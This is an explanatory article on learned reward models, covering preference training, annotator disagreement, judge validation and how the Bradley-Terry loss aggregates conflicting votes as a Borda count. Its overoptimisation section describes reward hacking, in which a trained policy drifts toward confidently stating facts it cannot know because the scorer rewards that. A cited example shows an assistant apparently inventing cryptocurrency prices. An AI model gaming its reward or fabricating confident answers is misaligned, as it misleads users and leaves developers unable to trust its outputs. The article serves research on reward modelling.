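# Limits of Learned Reward Models on Subjective Criteria and Tasks Needing External Knowledge

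## What a reward model is and what information it has

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to predict how highly people would rate the answer. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models late in development, when a language model can already write fluent text but has to learn which answers to give. They can use the score to train the language model further or to choose which of several drafts the user sees. Researchers call the language model that writes the answers the policy.

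Some answers can be scored without a reward model. A program can compare an arithmetic answer with the known result, or run code against its unit tests, which are small checks that the code does what it should. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), recommends making tasks checkable this way wherever possible. The program returns the same score every time and uses almost no compute, and a policy can hardly exploit it as long as passing the check is the actual goal.

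According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, programs cannot verify correctness for the vast majority of real-world tasks, and the quality of writing may be subjective. No test suite can check whether a condolence letter is tactful, for example. But people can compare two letters, and Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Developers train reward models on a limited number of these comparisons so that the models can score any answer.

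### From preference pairs to a score

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) describes the standard way to collect preference data. Developers sample two answers to a prompt from a policy that already follows instructions, and an annotator marks the better one. The two answers and the label form a preference pair. The label shows only that the annotator judged the "chosen" answer better than the other, so both may be right or both may be wrong.

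The reward model itself usually starts as a language model, to which developers add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. To learn that number from labels, they need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

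$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward model's score. Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. The gap is 2, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. A gap of 1 would give 73%, and a gap of 0 would give 50%. Scores of 103 and 101 would also give 88%, because the prediction depends only on the difference. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself and can't be treated as a pass mark.

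Training adjusts the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, it lowers the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the annotator picked A and 2.13 if the annotator picked B. The loss is about seventeen times as high when this confident prediction is wrong as when it is right.

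The formula has no term for who made the judgment or how strong their preference was. Annotators often record the strength of a preference, but most developers reduce it to chosen and rejected. Lambert reports that Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2 to keep that information, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far. In the version that Mahan and colleagues give, the policy π maximises the average of

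$$r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where the second term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen starting version, and β sets how much that matters. The other common use, best-of-n, leaves the policy's weights alone: draw n answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest.

### Types of reward model

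A scalar reward model outputs only a number. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, 2025) distinguishes it from two alternatives. A semi-scalar model writes a critique and also outputs a number. A generative reward model writes only text, and a simple rule extracts the score from it. When the generative model is a general chatbot model prompted for the job, people call it an LLM judge.

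The same team distinguishes pointwise scoring, which gives each answer its own score, from pairwise scoring, which picks the best answer. All the models below take the prompt and one or more answers as input.

| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Bradley-Terry model: one number per answer | PairRM: one number, whose sign gives the winner |
| Semi-scalar | CLoud: a critique, then one number per answer | LLM judge, using the probability of the word that names the winner |
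| Generative | DeepSeek-GRM: a critique containing a mark from 1 to 10 for each answer | LLM judge: a critique that ends by naming the winner |

A pairwise model cannot rate a single answer in isolation. If it compares every answer with every other, the work grows with the square of the number of answers, while the work of pointwise scoring grows linearly, as *RewardAnything* (2025) explains. A scalar model gives the same answer the same score each time, whereas a generative model can write several different critiques of it, and developers can add up the resulting scores. Writing these critiques makes the generative model much slower. Some generative models also write their own criteria first, as in the self-principled critique tuning that Liu and colleagues propose.

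Neither scalar nor generative reward models do better on every task. When Liu and colleagues built both on the same 27-billion-parameter language model, the scalar version scored 66.7% and the generative version 59.8% on a benchmark of checkable correctness. On RMB, a benchmark of general alignment, the scalar version scored 57.9% and the generative version 69.0%. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative models ranked answers much better than scalar models trained on the same preference data, but brought only marginal gains when their output was used as the score in reinforcement learning. Its explanation is that when a model reasons before its verdict, the probability it assigns to that verdict often collapses and no longer works as a measure of degree.

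A written critique lets a reader see which standard the model applied. Mahan and colleagues give the example of the request "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. Their trained generative model picked A and gave as its reason that the user had asked for two. The critique from an untrained LLM judge gave B credit for the more comprehensive list. A scalar model would have returned only two numbers, which would not show that the judgment involved a choice between favoring the exact number requested and favoring a fuller list.

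### What the scorer has to go on

When scoring an answer, a reward model has the prompt, the answer and its own weights. The weights hold its parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall without looking anything up, and the habits of judgement it learned from the labels. A generative reward model can reason at length, but only from the same material. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that LLM judges often evaluate answers just by reading them, and so may fail to verify even mechanical requirements such as a word limit.

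Two things that often decide whether an answer is good may be missing from all of this.

A reward model may lack information about whose standard applies. Suppose someone asks for a wedding toast, and one draft teases the groom about his old girlfriends while another is sweet and safe. Some families would love the teasing and others would be deeply offended, and the prompt doesn't indicate which kind of family this is. Humour at a wedding is a contested criterion, meaning that informed people disagree about it because their values or tastes differ, not because anyone is mistaken. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical case with higher stakes. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on ratings from its customers, most of whom are well off. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for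 low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less, which hurts the students who need it. The customers' income is hidden context, the paper's term for anything that influences a label but isn't given to the reward model.

The other is what is true in the world. Someone asks whether the pharmacy on the corner opens this Sunday. One answer says it is open until four, and the other says it is closed. Everyone wants the true answer, so this isn't a disagreement about values. But both answers read equally well, and the opening hours are not in the prompt and almost certainly not in the weights. The reward model as described so far can't call the pharmacy to check.

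Sometimes a reward model lacks both the relevant facts and the user's standards. Liu and colleagues print a conversation in which a user asked for five little-known cryptocurrencies under one dollar, with real-time prices, and then complained that the prices were wrong. In the first reply, the assistant admitted to having no live data and explained where to find it. The second reply contained an apology and a new set of prices. DeepSeek-GRM, their generative reward model, scored the first reply 7 and the second 5, but the benchmark's label favours the second. The model's critique rated the second reply well for price accuracy, although the model had no prices to check it against. Users will also differ on whether a candid "I can't" is better than an attempt at what they asked for. The paper counts the case as a failure of the reward model, which seems debatable. If the second reply's prices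 were made up, many people would agree with the model's ranking.

Both problems differ from labelling error. When an annotator misreads an answer or clicks the wrong side, a second look will usually catch the mistake, or the votes of a few colleagues will outweigh it. A second look at the wedding toasts leaves the annotators as divided as before, and collecting more labels only measures the division more precisely. In the pharmacy example, the label may be flawless because the annotator phoned and asked, but the reward model will still have to guess about the next pharmacy. Siththaranjan and colleagues count an annotator's random noise as hidden context too, which suits their mathematics, where noise and differing values are both unseen influences on a label. Separating errors from the other two problems still matters for anyone deciding what to fix, because stricter quality control reduces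 errors but does little for the rest.

Telling them apart in real data is harder. Liu and colleagues manually reviewed ten of DeepSeek-GRM's wrong verdicts from each benchmark. In a few, their annotator disagreed with the benchmark's label. They suggest that the label might be mistaken or the annotator biased, but the sample is too small to show which.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when further training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, and training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that score well because the approximation is wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for models trained on lists of criteria, where training pushes the policy to pass the judge in use at the time, which is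 not the same as meeting the goal the criteria represent. Suppose a reward model cannot check opening hours and scores a definite answer slightly above "I don't know, please ring them." A policy trained on those scores will drift towards stating hours confidently, right or wrong, and its average score will rise. Best-of-n carries a milder form of the risk, because drawing more answers raises the chance that the top one was chosen through a scoring mistake. The penalty for drift in reinforcement learning slows overoptimisation but does not correct the score.

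### What benchmark accuracy measures

Researchers usually test a reward model on prompts with ready-made answers, one of which the benchmark marks as best. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores that answer highest. With two answers per prompt, random guessing is right 50% of the time, and the leaderboard of *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark, lists "random" at 50.0. An accuracy of 75% on pairs is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. A reward model can also score below chance. One model on that leaderboard averages 66.1% but gets 34.9% in a single category, where always choosing the other answer would be more accurate. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses four answers for most prompts, which lowers chance on those prompts to 25%.

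Accuracy depends on the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. Only the order matters for best-of-n, and across 113 reward models Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and results when each model picked from 16 answers. Reinforcement learning is also affected by the gaps, and there accuracy was a much weaker predictor. In runs with 17 reward models, those with accuracies from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies, and some of the top scorers barely helped when they came from a different model family than the policy. The benchmark has a separate set of prompts to test the gaps. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should give them all similar scores, above that of any wrong answer.

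Measuring accuracy also requires a correct label, which limits what accuracy can show about missing standards and missing facts. Malik and colleagues chose tests of correctness partly because preference labels are subjective, and in the safety portion they took a conservative position where users might disagree about what a model should do. These choices make the measurement cleaner but leave fewer contested cases in the benchmark. For the factual portion, two language models judged each answer independently, and the team kept a label only when both agreed, with manual spot checks. If both models judged a false answer to be true, it could still enter the benchmark as correct, and a reward model that made the same error would gain a point for it.

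## What preference labels record when people disagree

A preference pair usually enters training with one label. Developers often ask a few annotators to judge the same pair and keep only the majority's choice, so a three-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Discarding the fourth annotator's vote does no harm if that annotator misread an answer. But if the fourth annotator wanted a short answer and the other three wanted a long one, the label omits a difference in preference that will also exist among users.

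### How often annotators disagree, and over what

Until recently, public preference datasets gave only one label per pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual votes behind two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. They choose the better answer or call a tie, and say whether any preference is slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rate the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point difference between the two answers as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

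A pair of answers counts as diverging here if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original HelpSteer2 release leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on it learns nothing from them.

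Two crowdworkers and two screened experts annotated each MultiPref pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. The expert and crowd verdicts differed about equally often (48% to 51% of pairs) whether the models that wrote the answers were close in overall quality or far apart.

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

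| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Vague prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one answer describes the server, the other imitates its command line | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | Gold or silver necklace as a gift: 356 words against 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Two kinds of hot pot: a numbered list against headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the manner of "Jabberwocky": two different nonsense poems | 14% | 22% |
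| Style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, with and without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Physically disciplining a pet: one answer objects, the other lists ways | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | A garbled sum: one answer gives up, the other has a go | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | A loaded question about Latinos: a general reply against a correction of the premise | 20% | 0% |
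| Errors | Mistakes in the answers | An algorithm for a problem in number theory: two different wrong ones | 14% | 24% |

Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. A measure that gives credit for partial overlap was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. So the categories are usable, though people applying them will often differ on a particular pair.

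Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and how annotators read vague prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. They inferred this from the answers, without asking the annotators. Even when one answer is seven times as long as the other, something other than length may have decided the vote. The errors category is different in kind, because an annotator who doesn't know number theory can't see that both algorithms are wrong, and more votes from similar annotators won't help.

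The hate speech dataset HateXplain provides more direct evidence because it includes annotators' reasons. Three crowdworkers labeled each of its 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set were split only between hateful and offensive. For these posts, they compared the highlights of each pair of annotators who chose different labels. In 58.2% of the comparisons, the words both people highlighted made up more than half of all the words either had highlighted, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Carelessness would not produce that much overlap. These annotators seem to have noticed the same thing but disagreed about whether it was hateful or offensive, although with three votes per post the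 researchers could not tell whether this reflected a lasting difference in values or a one-off interpretation.

### What reward models learn from divided pairs

In principle, a reward model could learn to give two answers similar scores when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and another on every vote as a separate example, so a three-to-one split produced three labels favoring one answer and one favoring the other. For each test pair, they computed the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator would prefer the answer the model scored higher. This probability is always at least 0.5.

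| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority label | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority label | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly ties | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, significant preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was about as decisive on divided pairs (0.798) as on agreed ones (0.786). It was most decisive on the 74 pairs where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. One plausible reason is that divided pairs often differ in some conspicuous way, such as length. If annotators prefer longer answers on average, the model can easily learn that preference and apply it confidently, even to pairs where many people prefer the shorter answer.

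Training on all votes made the model less confident everywhere, including where annotators agreed. On MultiPref, its confidence was 0.669 for agreed pairs and 0.663 for divided pairs, so it still could not distinguish them. On HelpSteer2, it was slightly more confident on agreed pairs (0.718) than on divided ones (0.678), but the majority-trained model already showed most of that difference. Shrinking every score gap by the same factor changes little in practice, because best-of-n would still pick the same answer, and in reinforcement learning the effect is the same as raising β, the weight on the penalty for drift.

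The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could predict that people would disagree. Suppose someone draws one strongly divided pair and one agreed pair at random and guesses that the pair with the smaller gap is the divided one. With the Bradley-Terry models, this guess was right 44% to 49% of the time, depending on the dataset and the training labels, compared with 50% for random guessing. A developer who has only these scores therefore can't find the contested pairs by looking for small gaps. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer.

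### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question the assumption made so far that a divided vote is a sign that people want different things, because some votes may not express a preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

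Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a non-attitude. Their best example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. A user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" One annotator rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out. Another annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A measurement artefact comes from the rating process. For example, an annotator gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words, probably because they hadn't read it the first time.

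Developers can test whether annotators are consistent by showing them the same item again after a delay, rewording it without changing its meaning, swapping the order of the two answers, or comparing ratings on items that concern the same value. These tests will not detect a disagreement between an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive and one who always takes it to mean informative, because both are consistent. Clearer instructions might end their disagreement.

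It is much less clear how common non-attitudes are. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Since they looked only at inconsistent ratings, these shares cannot be generalised to labels as a whole. The researchers also based the classification partly on content, counting greetings as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference anyone might have about them.

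In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts seemed to make the same request in different words, but 16.7% of the time an annotator's two ratings for a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. This difference may not be due to wording alone. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and annotators on average rated the second request 15 points lower, so perhaps many of them thought it was a different request.

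In a small retest of pairwise preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. People who choose their usual side 80% of the time would produce that result, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Four annotators with the same underlying preference and this level of inconsistency would fail to be unanimous on 59% of pairs, and an outsider could easily mistake them for a group with different tastes.

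The same arithmetic weakens Jha's evidence that it matters whom a developer hires. On the MultiPref pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The four wavering annotators, split into two groups of two, would choose opposite winners on about 11% of such pairs (leaving ties aside), even with no difference between the groups.

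I would not conclude that disagreement is mostly wavering.

The retest was very small, and votes for "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers dropped them from later tests. Zhang and colleagues had already excluded pairs with only slight preferences or ties. In 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, which is hard to explain as indecision between two nearly equal answers.

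### Whether filtering removes minority views

If some labels carry no preference, removing the people who produce them seems likely to improve the data. Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency score and split the group at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, and they take this as a sign that unstable ratings bias harm labels towards permissiveness.

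The 18.6% is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% comes from.

The inconsistency score is a bigger problem, because it measures how much an annotator's ratings vary across different prompts on a theme, such as self-harm, not whether the annotator gives the same rating on a retest. The score divides that variance by the variance expected from random sets of the same annotator's ratings. An annotator who rates everything about self-harm near 90 will therefore look consistent, while one who gives 10 to a question about which household items to lock away and 90 to a request for methods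 will look inconsistent, even if they would repeat both ratings a year later. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that run from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should give them a wide range of ratings.

This filter could remove real views, including those of a minority. It may favour people who judge by topic over people who judge case by case, and the second group could well be more permissive for considered reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter is unlikely to exclude one demographic group wholesale. But it could still remove a point of view without changing the demographic balance, because traits are a poor guide to opinions here. Li and colleagues found that annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits,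 while features of the prompts explained 27%.

Checking annotators with repeated items would be safer, because someone who disagrees with the majority still passes by giving the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting labels based on these checks produces a better reward model.

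### Choosing a judge when several labels are right

Zhang and colleagues had an LLM judge compare pairs of answers from MultiPref, and it declared a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). Picking a winner when people disagree can penalise a chatbot for a reasonable policy. The team looked at the 50 prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, that their own model predicted would be most divisive. In all 21 cases where the dispute was over complying or refusing, the benchmark's judge preferred the answer that complied. Answers that asked the user to clarify a vague request lost in five of six cases.

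Researchers commonly validate a judge by how often it matches the human majority, which assumes that each item has one right label. But people often accept more than one answer when they are allowed to. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers separately. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people who judged them. Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They attribute such results to differing cultural and historical frames. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same result on about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure is therefore good evidence that people accept several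 answers, but weak evidence about why they do.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, analyze how the choice of judge is affected when a single rater can consider more than one rating correct. Most rating tasks still force raters to choose one, which loses information. Suppose 100 people say whether a comment is toxic, and 45 say yes and 55 say no. Each person may think only one answer is defensible. Alternatively, 30 may think only "yes" is defensible, 40 may think only "no" is, and 30 may accept either and split evenly when forced to choose. The votes are the same, but in the second case 60 people consider "toxic" a reasonable label, instead of 45. A moderator who wants to remove whatever most people could reasonably call toxic should therefore remove the comment in the second case but not in the first, even though the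 majority label is "not toxic" in both.

Judges also differ in how they settle such cases, so a judge can match people's forced choices while disagreeing with them about which labels are acceptable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing full sets of acceptable labels. Among eight models compared on a toxicity task in an earlier version of the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the forced choices and Mistral Small ranked second to last. But Mistral Small was the best at reproducing people's decisions about what to filter, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse at this.

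Guerdan and colleagues had no data on which labels the human raters would have accepted, so they simulated it by assuming different rates at which someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. When that rate was low, comparing a judge with the full distribution of human votes worked nearly as well as their own method. The gap became large only once the rate reached roughly 20% to 30%. The size of the error in practice depends on the true rate, which nobody knows for these datasets.

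The easiest fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Alternatively, raters can tick every label they find reasonable, which takes more effort. In simulations where a dataset of forced choices already existed, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

Even with better questions, the result can depend on who answers them. Jha compared three LLM judges with MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The two groups still ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, but Jha estimates that on a leaderboard of ten models, there would be an 86% chance of at least one model changing rank when the annotators change.

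## How the training loss merges conflicting preferences

A developer can keep every vote instead of reducing each pair to its majority label, but the reward model still returns one score per answer, so training must merge the conflicting votes. The Bradley-Terry loss merges them using a specific voting rule, although few developers deliberately choose one.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

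Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the problem by adding one variable to the usual set-up. The value of answer a is u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, such as the annotator's income or the instructions they were following. For each z, the annotator picks the answer with the higher value, or tosses a coin if the two are equal. The reward model never receives z. Even unlimited data can only reveal the share of votes that a would get against b:

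$$p(a,b)=\Pr_z\big[u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_z\big[u(a,z)=u(b,z)\big]$$

The Borda count of an answer is its average share of the vote against all n candidate answers, counting it as tied with itself:

$$BC(a)=\frac1n\sum_b p(a,b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training scores option a higher than option b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent rule for elections in the 18th century.

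Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, nudging any one score up or down no longer helps, and for answer a this means that

$$\frac1n\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=BC(a)$$

The left side is the vote share the model predicts for a, averaged over its rivals. It is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so a higher Borda count requires a higher score. Only the averages have to match, so the model can be wrong about every pair. Ernst Zermelo found this equation in 1929 while working out how to rate players from tournament results.

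The theorem assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The version by Halpern and colleagues relaxes the condition on pairs. The result still holds if the developer draws both answers independently from the same distribution, but rival answers that are drawn more often get more weight in the average.

### Strong preferences count no more than weak ones

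This rule leaves out how much each user benefits, which matters for the college-admissions assistant from earlier. Suppose answer P explains the Pell Grant and answer O covers something else. O is worth 1 to 80% of users, P is worth 10 to the other 20%, and each answer is worth nothing to the other group. The mean benefit is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for O and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for P.

Each user votes for the answer that is better for them, so O gets 80% of the votes. The loss is lowest when σ(r(O) − r(P)) = 0.8, so the reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of O. Even if the grant were worth 1,000 to the students who need it, the votes and the gap would be the same.

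Reinforcement learning can then widen the gap. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of O over P by e^(1.39/β), where β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If the starting policy gives the two answers equally often, then with β = 1 the trained policy gives O 80% of the time, which matches the vote. With β = 0.1, the odds are about a million to one (4¹⁰), and low-income students would almost never hear about the grant.

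A better loss function can't recover the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations, in both of which answer a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, answer b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for a mean of 1. In the second, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for a mean of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between a and b, so any method that uses only these votes must rank the answers the same way in both, and will be wrong in one of them.

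They also identify a case where comparisons are enough. If people's departures from the average value are random, independent and equally spread for every answer, training ranks answers by mean benefit. This assumption may fairly describe ordinary noise in judging which of two summaries is clearer. It doesn't fit the Pell Grant example, where opinions of P vary far more than opinions of O.

Each person contributes to an answer's Borda count the answer's percentile rank among all the answers by that person's own standards, so the difference between a good answer and a life-changing one shrinks to a few places in a ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this loss of information can also be a safeguard, since a system that gave full weight to extreme preferences could end up serving whichever group held them.

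### A losing answer can decide the winner

With three answers, the result also depends on which answers the developer chose to compare. Suppose there are three drafts of a wedding toast: A teases the groom, B is sweet, and C is a clumsier version of B. If 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then 60% prefer A to each of the others, but everyone prefers B to C. B's average share against its two rivals is (40% + 100%)/2 = 70%, while A's is 60% and C's is 20%. B therefore gets the highest score, although A would score higher if the developer compared only A and B.

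Solving the equations for these votes puts B about 0.31 above A, and A about 1.24 above C. The fitted model then gets all three comparisons wrong, while each answer's average comes out right:

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

If the developer never includes C, A's reward is higher than B's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently, B's reward is higher once C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. How often C appears can therefore determine whether the policy learns to write A or B, even though nobody ranks C first.

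Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same pattern of votes, with five people choosing among colours, and call the result counterintuitive. The result can be defended, though, because 40% of the annotators rank A last and none rank B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over ones with narrower but stronger support. Critics usually complain that this rewards blandness.

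The Borda count can also misrank answers when no majority is outvoting a needy minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers whose mean values are 6, 2.8 and 2. In every pair, most people prefer the answer with the higher mean. The Borda count still ranks the second answer above the first, by 0.60 to 0.57, because the second beats the weakest answer more reliably than the first does.

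This dependence on the candidates is a bigger problem for language models than for elections, because language models tend to produce many slightly different versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies can change the scores of unrelated answers. They describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues, which weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so that an answer in a crowded region counts for less. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness, and it isn't obvious whether two toasts are versions of the same answer if one jokes about an old girlfriend and the other about a bad haircut.

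Taking the majority label for each pair of answers before training changes the rule again. Training then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in head-to-head votes, known as the Copeland rule. A beats both of its rivals, so A wins. The same annotators with the same opinions produce a different winner depending on a step many developers treat as data cleaning.

### How closely real reward models follow the theorem

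A real reward model can't score each answer independently, because the same weights produce all the scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) notes that a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, can't implement the Borda rule. According to the paper, such a model can also do worse than Borda by ranking an answer below one that every annotator likes less. This happens when fitting most of the comparisons requires weights that reverse the unanimous one. Later work extended the result to more flexible models, but the result shows only that the failure is possible, not that it is common.

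Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how training merges conflicting labels in a language model, using HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. At first, the reward models could predict from the prompt which standard applied. The researchers therefore hid the standard by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from a chatbot.

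| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful answer about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. Because the researchers had to hide the standard deliberately, the experiment gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show that mixing two sets of instructions can do the same kind of damage as mixing two groups of people.

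### Annotators can gain by misreporting

In the toast example, the people who want A can make A win without changing any of their votes about A. If a third of them (a fifth of all annotators) falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average share drops from 70% to 60%, level with A's, and one more false vote puts A ahead.

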